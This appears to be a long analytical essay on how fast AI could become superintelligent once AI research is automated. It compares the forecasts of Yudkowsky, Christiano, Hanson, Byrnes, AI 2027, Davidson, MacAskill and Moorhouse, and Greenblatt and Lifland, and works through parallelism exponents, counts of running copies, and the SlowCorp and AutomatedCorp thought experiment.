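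Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions would come first, but he thought they might not matter much. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argued that an AI built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights wouldn't necessarily be 95% as capable as one built with all 20. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added fairly little to existing AI technology but was far stronger than earlier programs. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with almost all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

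He also thought Christiano had missed a lesson of human evolution. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small number of genetic changes to an ape produced a brain that could learn nuclear physics as well as toolmaking. Small changes to a design can therefore give it much wider abilities, and AI developers might come across such changes too.

These examples are good evidence that a small change in design can have a very large effect, but they don't show how long it takes to find the change. If the twentieth insight takes 30 years to discover, the research gap after the nineteenth is 30 years, even if the insight fits on one page. The gap is small only if the last insight is easy to find or we start measuring after someone has found it.

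In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, starts measuring at that later point. He doesn't expect large language models (LLMs) such as Claude ever to become superintelligent. He expects a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. He guesses that once that AI does anything clearly impressive, people would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.

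Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years with no help from AI. A two-year takeoff would then require a multiplier of only 1, so the takeoff could be fast even if AI never improved itself. Byrnes expects the takeoff to last between zero and two years, and thinks a single training run might take the AI from unimpressive to superintelligent.

The forecast for *AI 2027* implies a human staff of about 1,700 working for 114 years, or roughly 190,000 person-years. The scenario itself reaches millions of person-years because its AI copies work in parallel, which makes each one's labour worth less. Both figures are thousands of times higher than Byrnes's. In Bostrom's terms, the *AI 2027* forecasters expect a fast takeoff because effort rises even faster than difficulty, whereas Byrnes expects one because the difficulty will be low.

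He gives several reasons for such a small number:

- The cortex, the outer part of the brain, seems to use much the same learning method throughout. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and the same design enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.
- LLMs became useful early because they imitate text that people wrote. Brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so most of the research would come before it could do anything LLMs can't. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch: getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it much better than any human took little extra work.
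- Developers could quickly improve a working brain-like AI by making it larger, running it faster or copying it.

Byrnes also asks people who expect a slower takeoff what bottleneck would let an AI do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, since he can't think of one.

### Does a simple idea leave little work?

Inefficiency is a plausible bottleneck. The first brain-like AI to match a human expert might need a thousand times the computing power of a brain. Its developers could run it in a large data centre, where it would already be valuable, and then spend years making it more efficient and capable. Byrnes thinks they would find most of the efficiency gains earlier, while the AI still seemed irrelevant. He expects human-level AI eventually to need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. That may be possible, but the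 first version could be far less efficient.

A simple core idea doesn't guarantee quick development either. A short guide could explain the basic design of an LLM, but companies still spent years finding the improvements that made these models so capable. In July 2026 Byrnes added a note arguing that people overstate this long series of improvements, and that it came from LLMs' dependence on data and computing power and so wouldn't happen again with brain-like AI.

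Evolution gives some reason to expect several steps. It works through small changes that usually have to be useful when they appear, so the brain's learning method probably combines many separate innovations. A laboratory that had found half of them might have a useful AI and still have a lot of research left to do. But engineers wouldn't necessarily find them in the order that evolution did, so the first half they found might not work without the rest, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

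The AlphaZero comparison also supports Byrnes's view less than it first appears. AlphaZero improved very quickly, but chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to get from competent play to beating the best humans, so people had plenty of warning that machines were catching up.

Byrnes's estimate is about a kind of AI that didn't yet exist when he wrote, and he says he doesn't defend his claim that LLMs will fall short. If superintelligence does come from LLMs, Christiano's view fits better, because LLMs became useful long before they came close to superintelligence. Both views could also be right about different periods, if LLMs improve gradually for years until someone discovers a better kind of AI.

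### How much ability does a year of progress buy?

Even people who agree on the amount of progress can disagree about how capable it would make AI. Greenblatt tried to work out how capable AI would become in the first year after it takes over all AI research. He guessed that better software would multiply effective compute by a million that year, which is about five years of progress at the usual pace.

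He speculated that each tenfold gain could give a company three times as many copies of its AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and performing about 1.2 standard deviations better. The standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities are spread. Someone one standard deviation above the median does better than about 84% of their profession, and the best person in a profession of two million is about five above the median. Six tenfold gains would add 7.2 standard deviations. An AI that started slightly below the best human would end up about six standard deviations above that person, a larger lead than the best human has over the median.

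The figure of 1.2 is very uncertain. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. By Greenblatt's calculations, it scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT (an American college entrance exam), 1.2 higher on the law school entrance exam and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. Estimates based on Go programs range from 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold gain in effective compute, and those based on the relationship between brain size and IQ range from 2 to 6, depending on how one compares a larger brain with a larger AI. A millionfold increase in effective compute is six tenfold gains, so it adds 6 standard deviations if each gain adds 1, and 36 if each adds 6.

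The choice of scale makes an even bigger difference. Greenblatt also tried measuring ability by rank, with each tenfold gain improving an AI's rank 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best in a profession to 50th. An AI that began as the tenth best researcher would, after six gains, be as good as the best researcher on about six million Earths. If each gain instead added 1.2 standard deviations, the AI would be as good as the best researcher on more than a billion trillion Earths. Human ability must reach its limits long before that, so no such person could exist. The two scales give similar results for ordinary professionals but very different ones for AI far beyond them, which is the range that matters for takeoff forecasts.

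A third approach, close to the one in *AI 2027*, uses neither scale. Greenblatt supposed that AI takes two years, at the usual pace, to get from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best. Another five years of progress would then put it 2.5 times that distance beyond the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superintelligent AI researcher is only twice that distance beyond the best, so it would be four years away rather than 19.

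Much of the difference comes from how a year of progress is defined. Greenblatt's years include the usual growth in staff and computing power, while Kokotajlo and Lifland hold both fixed, so progress slows as the easier discoveries run out. They also assume that getting from median to best takes five years instead of two. To reach the same AI within a month, research would need a multiplier of 48 on Greenblatt's assumptions and 228 on theirs. The first multiplier covers all AI progress, while the second covers only software.

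## What could hundreds of thousands of emulated researchers do in a month?

People who think AI research could go dozens or hundreds of times faster than it does with human researchers usually point to how many researchers a company could have once software can do the job. The company could run the software faster than a brain works and make as many copies as its chips can run. "Emulated researcher" originally meant a simulation of a particular person's brain, but the term now covers any AI that can do a human researcher's work.

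### One mind, a million times faster

Yudkowsky imagined a mind that works like a human one but runs a million times faster, so that it lives through a year in about 31 seconds. In his example, this mind works out how proteins fold, designs some useful ones and orders them from a laboratory. He guessed that the proteins would arrive in about a week. The thinking takes hardly any of that time, and the wait for delivery feels to the mind like 19,000 years.

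In a month, a mind running a million times faster than normal would do 83,000 years of thinking, and each thought could build on the one before. A million copies running at normal speed would do the same total amount, but none of them would have spent more than a month on a problem. If research has many steps that depend on earlier steps, the million copies would get less done than the single fast mind.

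### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson described a world of copied brains during the 2008 debate. He expected the first emulation to be very expensive to run. He thought its makers would find shortcuts in the simulation that easily cut the cost by several factors of ten, before further savings became hard to find. Once an emulation cost less than a human worker's wages, companies would use emulations throughout the economy, which would then grow much faster. He didn't think any project would get much more than a year ahead of its rivals.

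He later estimated how this would affect AI research, by which he meant writing intelligent software instead of copying brains. He thought that at past rates it would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries is 20 doublings. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an emulated economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months.

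That is 150 years of research in ten months, a progress multiplier of 180, though Hanson doubted that AI would take off suddenly. He expected everything else to speed up just as much. Economies grow mainly through innovation, so he expected AI research to go faster only because innovation in general did. He also expected emulations to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling of the economy, which means about 1,200 times human speed. They would experience the ten months as at least a thousand years.

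Hanson contrasted this with a more dramatic calculation that he attributed to his critics. Suppose AI has had about a thousand average researchers at any one time, and a million emulations replace them, each 100 times as good as the average researcher and a million times as fast. Research would then go 100 billion times faster, and three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

The cost alone rules this out for a long time. A copy that runs a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so this workforce would cost at least as much as a trillion emulations at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could spend that much on one field.

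Hanson also argued that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Where economists had measured the effect, he said, progress seemed to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. This objection is weaker than the one about cost. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and with research going 316,000 times faster, three centuries of work would still take only a little over eight hours.

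### Would the copies work on AI?

Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2008 debate, objected that the first project with affordable emulations wouldn't spread them evenly across the economy. It would use them to improve emulations. He described such a project with three quantities: its hardware (h), the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run (e), and the research done so far, in researcher-years (s). Research accumulates at the rate:

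ds/dt = h × e

Better software raises e, so research accumulates faster on the same hardware. If 5,000 people had taken four years to build the first affordable emulation, the total would be 20,000 researcher-years. A million copies would do that much work in about a week.

Hanson replied that using its own emulations wouldn't really be cheap for the project, because it could have rented them out instead. Shulman answered that as long as only one project knew how to make affordable emulations, it would get far more research for its money than anyone else. AI companies have so far behaved more as Shulman expected. Chan and colleagues point out that when these companies have systems that can automate AI research, they use them internally first.

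Hanson also had the order of events wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while ordinary AI programs already do research tasks that he thought were centuries away. This weakens his argument that AI research would only keep pace with everything else. In his scenario, the workers were emulations, and AI was one of many products they might develop. If the workers are AI programs, improving AI also improves the workers.

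Shulman's equation has a different weakness. It counts every researcher-year equally, whether a thousand people work for a thousand years or a million people work for one year.

### How many copies the chips can run

The number of copies a company can run is its available computing power divided by the computing power one copy uses. In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson started with the chips that train a model, since the company can run the model on them once training ends.

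He took an estimate that training GPT-4 required 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and assumed the training lasted four months, which works out to about 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. GPT-4 needs roughly 10¹² calculations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, so the chips that trained it could produce 3 million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second for each task, they could work on 300,000 tasks at once.

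Davidson then imagined two successors, each ten times the size of the model before it and trained on ten times as much data. Each step multiplies the computing power needed for training by 100, but the computing power needed to run a copy by only ten. The number of copies therefore rises tenfold each time, to 3 million and then 30 million. If the second successor were as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow about 100,000-fold, from hundreds to tens of millions.

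The extra copies come from the extra data, not the larger model. A model ten times the size takes ten times as much compute both to train and to run, so the number of copies stays the same. Ten times the data increases only the compute needed for training. To finish training in the same four months, the company needs ten times as many chips, which can later run ten times as many copies.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day on the chips that run its finished models. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. They say the result could be off by about a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands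 that leading AI companies employ.

Both estimates measure how much text the chips can produce and assume that the text is as good as a researcher's thinking. By Davidson's method, OpenAI could run GPT-4 on 300,000 tasks at once in 2023, but this didn't give it 300,000 more researchers. Chan and colleagues also assume that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as the systems of 2026. If it cost 100 times as much, their central estimate would fall to 200,000. OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to reach even 200,000, because it can produce only 10¹³ tokens a day.

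The number of emulated researchers could also grow quickly. The price of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, although some of that came from better hardware. Chan and colleagues expect that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years.

A company could also use its chips to run fewer copies at higher speed. In Davidson's example, the same chips could run 10 million copies at human speed, a million at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at 100 times.

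### 330,000 copies for a month

*AI 2027* combines large numbers with high speed. In October 2027, the company in the scenario has 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking at 57 times human speed. Byrnes worked out how much labour they supply in that month:

330,000 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.57 million researcher-years

If researchers lose no efficiency by working in parallel, a team of 100 would need about 15,700 years to do as much work. Byrnes asked what researchers would be doing all that time.

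One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that the answer depends on how much is lost. The company has 3,300 times as many researchers as the team of 100. If the extra numbers are worth only as much as making the team 50 times faster, the month is equivalent to far less work:

50 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 240 years

The parallelism exponent, λ, expresses this loss as a single number. N times as many researchers speed up research by N to the power λ, so the forecaster's example implies that 3,300^λ = 50. Solving for λ gives:

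λ = ln 50 ÷ ln 3,300 ≈ 0.48

This is close to Hanson's square root (λ = 0.5). But the forecaster offered the factor of 50 as an illustration, and other values give very different results. The company still has only one month's worth of computing power, so the last column of the table shows how much of it the team would have for each year of the team's work.

| λ | Speedup from 3,300 times the staff | One month equals this much work by a team of 100 | Company computing time per year of team work |
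|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 15,700 years | 3 minutes |
| 0.75 | 435 | 2,070 years | 21 minutes |
| 0.48 | 50 | 240 years | 3 hours |
| 0.25 | 8 | 36 years | 20 hours |
| 0 | 1 | 4.75 years | 6 days |

Even on the forecaster's figure, the team of 100 would have 240 years to think but only about three hours a year on the company's computers. It could plan its experiments extremely carefully but couldn't run many.

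When λ is below 1, making copies faster speeds up research more than increasing their number by the same factor. At a λ of 0.48, 57 times as many copies make research only about 7 times faster, whereas copies that think 57 times as fast do 57 times as much thinking. In Davidson's example, 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed would do almost 11 times as much as 10 million at human speed. This assumes that faster copies cost no more per token.

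The result also depends on whom the copies are compared with. The 330,000 copies are only 194 times as many as the forecast's human staff of about 1,700. At the same λ, they would do about 60 years of that staff's work in a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected less progress than this. Their multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher gives about two years of software progress in a month, partly because researchers also have to wait for experiments. Their multiplier of 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher gives 21 years.

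### Does superintelligence need that much work?

Byrnes took the 1.57 million researcher-years as a sign that the *AI 2027* forecast was too slow. He guessed at the time that inventing a new kind of AI would take dozens or hundreds of researcher-years, and later lowered this to between 0 and 30. At the rate in the scenario, the copies supply 100 researcher-years of labour in under three minutes, so if his first guess was right, training the new system would take longer than inventing it.

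The same figure can also be used to defend the scenario against critics, who often say that forecasts of a fast takeoff treat superintelligence as easy to build. *AI 2027* seems to treat it as hard to build, since its imaginary company spends more than a million researcher-years on it in a single month.

Neither argument works as it stands, because the figure measures how much labour the company has, not how much the job requires. If a thousand people search a field for an hour and one of them finds a lost ring, the search took a thousand person-hours, but a single person might have found the ring in fifty. With a λ of 0.48, the team of 100 would do the month's work in about 24,000 researcher-years, 66 times fewer than the copies use. The forecaster expected the copies to waste a lot of work in this way, by putting enormous effort into choosing, running and interpreting each experiment and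 by exploring many theoretical ideas that led nowhere.

Byrnes's question still stands with the smaller number, since 24,000 is far more than a few hundred. The forecaster argued for a large number by starting from current research, estimating that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand researcher-years go into frontier AI each year. He thought the gap between useful AI and superintelligence was probably more than one year of progress at that rate. After allowing for diminishing returns, limited computing power and the losses from parallel work, he expected the total to be at least in the thousands. He put a takeoff like Byrnes's at roughly the 95th percentile for speed. But his numbers come from language models, and Byrnes was talking about a kind of AI that might develop very differently.

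Another participant suggested that the world is complicated, and that an AI able to make everything people make, even pencils, would need to master a huge number of fields. Byrnes answered that researchers don't teach AI one field at a time. Language models can answer textbook questions about injection-moulding machines although nobody designed them to, and evolution didn't prepare the human brain for such machines either. This is a good argument against the idea that researchers must work through every field in turn, but answering textbook questions is much easier than running a factory.

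Another suggestion was that the amount of work depends on the method. Today's researchers mostly try many things and keep what works, and hundreds of very able people working this way make fairly steady progress. If AI researchers only did the same thing faster, they might need millions of researcher-years. They would need far fewer if they were good enough to find a better approach, and Byrnes expects a fast takeoff in that case.

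### Is a copy as good as a new colleague?

Nobody has measured λ for copies of an AI, so forecasters borrow values from human research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. At that value, a hundred times as many researchers make research about 30 times faster. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, an average of estimates for three subfields of AI research. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace.

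In the *AI 2027* example, a λ of 1.40 would make the month worth about 400,000 years of work by the team of 100, which is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues use that value to model a workforce that grows over time, and they warn that such equations may fail for extremely large workforces. However many researchers there are, they have to solve some problems in sequence.

Copies might do better or worse than the human figures suggest. In an online discussion, one participant imagined a talented engineer called Ava and a machine that could duplicate her. The copies would all start with the same ideas and training, but they could learn new fields and think of new ideas. They would also all be as good as Ava, whereas a company that hires people soon runs out of the best candidates, so its later hires are worse on average.

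Work on human researchers gives this argument some support. In a 2024 paper cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers comes from a decline in their average ability. Adding copies of an AI wouldn't lower the average. If this raised λ halfway from 0.75 to 1, to about 0.88, the month in *AI 2027* would be worth 5,700 years of team work instead of 2,070.

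The other participant agreed that a few more Avas would be nearly as good as a few more engineers, but disagreed that a company could consist only of Avas. They would all have the same biases and overlook the same things, the participant argued, whereas science often advances because people with different backgrounds disagree. Ava's defender had also argued that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel. The other participant replied that quality matters more than quantity in this kind of work, and doubted that asking five copies of ChatGPT for research ideas would produce ideas five times as good.

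How much the lack of variety matters probably depends on the task. Ten thousand Avas could fix ten thousand separate bugs with little waste. But if they all had to decide which line of research to pursue next, most would make the same choice and few would try the alternatives. Shulman suggested letting an emulation study a new field at high speed and then copying the trained emulation. A company could get specialists in hundreds of fields this way, though they would all share Ava's taste in problems.

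### Smarter researchers or more of them?

A company could also use its gains to get better researchers instead of more of them. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the world", a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed and voted on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show that one exceptional mind can be worth a vast number of others. It is an extreme case, because the world team had to agree on each move, while a laboratory can divide up its work.

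To compare the quality of researchers with their number, Davidson supposed, as an illustration, that making every researcher one standard deviation more productive would speed up research 1.5 times, as much as tripling their number would. He then assumed that each further standard deviation would have the same effect again. On these assumptions, researchers 5.7 standard deviations more productive would make progress ten times as fast, which would otherwise take about 500 times as many people.

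Davidson didn't think that 500 average researchers could replace a genius, and he suspected that no number of them could. His model converts ability into an equivalent number of copies and assumes that more copies keep helping at the same rate. He called both steps unrealistic but hoped that the errors would roughly cancel, because most of the "copies" in the model stand for greater ability.

His main estimates imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute would produce AI researchers who work 4 times as fast. When he checked this against the survey behind *AI 2027* and Greenblatt's estimates, he got only 2.2 times. After three tenfold increases, research would be 64 times as fast using the first figure and 11 times as fast using the second.

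Both figures come from differences between people, and there is some reason to expect larger gains beyond the human range. An AI smarter than anyone before it might easily find many ideas that no person could have had. But copying the best researchers may help less than their records suggest. Hanson pointed out that researchers' publications vary much more than anyone could have predicted. If luck or a good match with a particular field explains part of a star's success, copies of that person working in other fields won't do as well.

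### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the thought experiment from AI to the whole of science and technology. They ask how much research the world would need to make a century of progress, at the pace of the last hundred years, in ten years. Their calculation uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is 0.75, as before. The exponent β measures how much harder discoveries become as technology advances. It is 2.4, so each time technology doubles, its growth rate with the same researchers falls to about a fifth of what it was.

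Human research effort has grown by about 4% a year, and with these values technology improves by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). To make progress ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. Then it has to grow ten times as fast as usual, by 40% a year, to keep up with the increasing difficulty. That multiplies it by another 29 over the decade:

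21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

So the world would need roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or about one doubling a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than this. Their conservative scenario begins when AI does as much research as all human researchers combined. Training runs no longer grow, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. But each year software becomes 2.5 times more efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles, so AI research effort becomes five times larger each year. After ten years it has grown 10-million-fold, and the equation gives more than 300 years of progress.

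The conclusion doesn't depend much on the value of λ. If λ were 0.48, the first jump would have to be about 118-fold instead of 21.5-fold. The 40% growth rate would stay the same, because past growth fixes the ratio between λ and β. The world would need about 3,400 times as much research effort, still far less than 10 million times.

It depends on AI being able to replace everything researchers do. The equation has no separate term for experiments, equipment or clinical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that only the average rate of progress has to increase, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. That might count as a century of progress by their measure, but a world with a hundred years of new mathematics and no new medicines would look very different from one that had lived through another century.

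The calculation also assumes that λ stays the same while research effort grows 10-million-fold. Following a suggestion from the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a different equation, in which extra researchers become less and less useful. Each tenfold increase in research effort adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate of technology, so a 10-million-fold increase raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, or 13 times the starting rate. That is only slightly more than the tenfold speedup they need for a century of progress in a decade, and this version leaves out the rising difficulty of new discoveries. They accept that the case is no longer clear once that difficulty is included.

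## What would a laboratory with fewer researchers and less time achieve?

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) estimate how much automation would speed up research by guessing how a laboratory would do with a fraction of its staff and hardly any time. People have experience of working short-handed and in a hurry, so this is easier to guess than how fast AI would improve with 200,000 copies of a great researcher, which nobody can yet test.

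### Three companies

The thought experiment compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has a smaller, less talented staff and only a week to work. AutomatedCorp has handed all its research over to AI. An H100-year is the work one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
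|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All equal to the median at a leading AI company | A few hundred experienced people and the best others it could hire quickly | All equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Computing power in H100-years (chips × time) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
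| Labour in researcher-years (staff × time) | 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |

SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp have the same total computing power if a week counts as a fiftieth of a year. (With 52 weeks in a year, SlowCorp has 9.6 million H100-years.) But NormalCorp has 250 times as much total labour as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp.

AutomatedCorp's 50 years are one calendar year as experienced by AIs that work 50 times as fast as people. AutomatedCorp has 10 million chips during that year, as NormalCorp does. But each chip does only a fiftieth as much computing per year that the AIs experience, so the table lists 200,000. The speed of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working day and night. Both the speed and the number of copies are close to those in *AI 2027*.

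The comparison slightly favors AutomatedCorp. Running the AI researchers uses a fifth of its chips, leaving about 8 million H100-years for experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the copies think differently enough that they don't all miss the same ideas. They describe a company some time after it first automates its research, when the AIs have come to need little compute to run.

### The argument

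1. With the same computing power, SlowCorp would make much less progress than NormalCorp.
2. The number, speed and skill of researchers must therefore matter a great deal, at least up to NormalCorp's level.
3. AutomatedCorp is ahead of NormalCorp in the same three ways, and by at least as much.
4. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits ran out exactly at NormalCorp's level.
5. AutomatedCorp should therefore make much more progress than NormalCorp.

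Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guessed that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If the two steps are symmetrical, AutomatedCorp would make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp. His best guess was 20 times. Both figures are for software progress only. He thought that if the speedup was above 20, the first year would probably bring at least three years' worth of overall AI progress, even if new ideas became harder to find.

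By the same reasoning, someone who thinks SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation. The view that needs explaining is that slower researchers would cripple a company but much faster ones would barely help it.

A simple formula from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives results close to Greenblatt's. In it, the pace of software progress rises with researchers' speed to the power 0.5 and their number to the power 0.3. Before counting differences in skill, the formula makes AutomatedCorp 23 times as productive as NormalCorp (50^0.5 × 50^0.3) and NormalCorp 11 times as productive as SlowCorp (50^0.5 × 5^0.3). The match with Greenblatt's results doesn't support the assumption of symmetry, because the formula already contains it. In any formula of this type, if a tenth of the staff makes a company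 half as fast, ten times the staff must make it twice as fast.

Davidson and Houlden list a similar thought experiment, in which 30 times fewer researchers work 30 times more slowly, as one way to estimate the initial speedup from automation. They conclude from it only that the multiplier would be big. Their median estimate of the multiplier is 8, with a range from 2 to 32, for a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally good AIs working 30 times as fast. They chose a cautious figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

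### Is SlowCorp a fair mirror image?

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several ways the step down from NormalCorp to SlowCorp might differ from the step up to AutomatedCorp. Extra researchers help less as a team grows, so they gave AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, but SlowCorp a fifth as many. This amounts to a parallelism exponent (λ) of 0.7 for the step down and 0.3 for the step up, so each change in staff has about a threefold effect.

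The difference in skill is harder to balance. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp brings everyone else up to the level of the best. If a handful of exceptional people produce most of the important ideas, losing them would hurt more than adding thousands more like them would help. Greenblatt and Lifland considered making every researcher at SlowCorp worse and every researcher at AutomatedCorp better by the same amount, but decided against it because readers would have to imagine researchers better than any human.

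People also need a few days to get started, so they may get more than 50 times as much done in a year as in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to make up for this. They add that people might similarly get more than 50 times as much done in 50 years as in one, but concede that the one-week deadline probably distorts the comparison more.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a more serious problem. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, and can't use them well with current methods. Its largest training runs wouldn't finish within the week. If researchers had always been this scarce, companies would have automated far more of their routine testing and found ways to finish a big training run in a day. Much of SlowCorp's loss therefore comes from how sudden the change is. AutomatedCorp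 has no equivalent gain, since its researchers have plenty of time to adapt to their unusual mix of labour and chips.

The commenter thought the right comparison was with a SlowCorp that had developed in a world where researchers were scarce, but had no idea how well such a company would do. This weakens the argument considerably, because the argument relies on people having a clear intuition about SlowCorp, and they mainly have one about the version that isn't a fair comparison.

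### Have companies already found the right balance?

AI companies choose how to split their spending between staff and chips. If they have chosen well, a big change in either direction gives them a worse mix, and a shortage may hurt more than a surplus helps. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat farm, which would lose most of its harvest with a hundredth of its usual water but wouldn't grow much more wheat with a hundred times the usual amount.

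They doubt that this makes a big difference, for two reasons. First, the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and 2025. Labour and chips both remained useful throughout, so research doesn't seem to depend on keeping the ratio between them within a narrow range. Second, companies can't pay people to think 50 times as fast, so they could never balance the speed of their researchers against chips.

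The second reason is convincing, but the first is open to dispute. Another commenter argued that research is limited by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best systems. Those systems have grown along with the supply of chips, so this number may have changed very little since 2012. A reply suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a training run about a thousand times smaller. It could then run many experiments near that size, but would lose slightly over four years of software progress. The commenter found this plausible, but doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on systems as small as GPT-2, which may have been too weak to show whether the idea worked.

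Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as much computing power. Their best AI researchers are only as good as the median human ones. For these aliens, switching to human researchers would be much like moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. They would be badly wrong to conclude that faster and better researchers would hardly help. Anyone who concludes the same about AutomatedCorp needs evidence that the human case is different.

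Human researchers often say they need more chips, whereas the aliens would struggle to keep theirs busy. This suggests that a lack of computing power already holds people back more than it would the aliens. This evidence isn't decisive, because the aliens might also want more chips to run larger experiments or search automatically through thousands of designs.

### Discoveries that cannot be split up

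Some research has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of new engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He argues that with any given set of tools, only so many researchers can do useful work at once, and any more add nothing.

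A fixed λ, even one as low as 0.3, doesn't allow for such a ceiling. But a ceiling on the number of useful researchers would have a limited effect on Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate. They count AutomatedCorp's 50-fold increase in staff as only about a threefold gain, so most of its advantage comes from speed. Even if NormalCorp's 4,000 researchers had already reached the ceiling, AutomatedCorp's researchers would still think 50 times as fast. Trammell also expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results without years of training.

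Waiting for experiments is a bigger problem, because it reduces the value of speed. A three-month training run takes three months however fast the researchers think, and those at AutomatedCorp would experience it as more than 12 years. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this difference by imagining that all three companies can complete the same number of training runs in sequence. One commenter found this impossible, because he kept picturing SlowCorp with slow hardware instead of scarce researchers.

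Many experiments might be much shorter by then. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that better software would let AutomatedCorp train a system about as capable as GPT-4 with 15,000 H100-hours. If the work can be split efficiently across chips, 10,000 of them could do that in an hour and a half. But if an important discovery depends on a series of full-size training runs, faster thinking can only shorten the time between them.

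### Two curves that agree about SlowCorp

A numerical example shows how much the argument leaves open. Let L be the amount of research labour compared with NormalCorp's, combining number, speed and skill, and hold computing power fixed. Two possible formulas for the pace of research are:

curve A: pace = L^0.595

curve B: pace = (½ × L^−0.2 + ½)^−5

Curve B comes from an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, so the pace can never exceed (½)^−5, which is 32. With the exponent used in curve A, both curves give the same pace for a company with a fiftieth of NormalCorp's labour.

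| Labour compared with NormalCorp | Pace on curve A | Pace on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1/10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 160 | 20 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 |

On both curves, a company with a fiftieth of NormalCorp's labour would progress at a tenth of its pace. With 50 times the labour, research would go ten times as fast on curve A and five times as fast on curve B. Greenblatt and Lifland's figures give AutomatedCorp about 160 times NormalCorp's labour before counting skill (50 for speed and slightly over 3 for numbers). With that much labour, research would go 20 times as fast on curve A, which matches the best guess, and about 7 times as fast on curve B. To reach 20 times on curve B, a company would need more than 100,000 times NormalCorp's labour.

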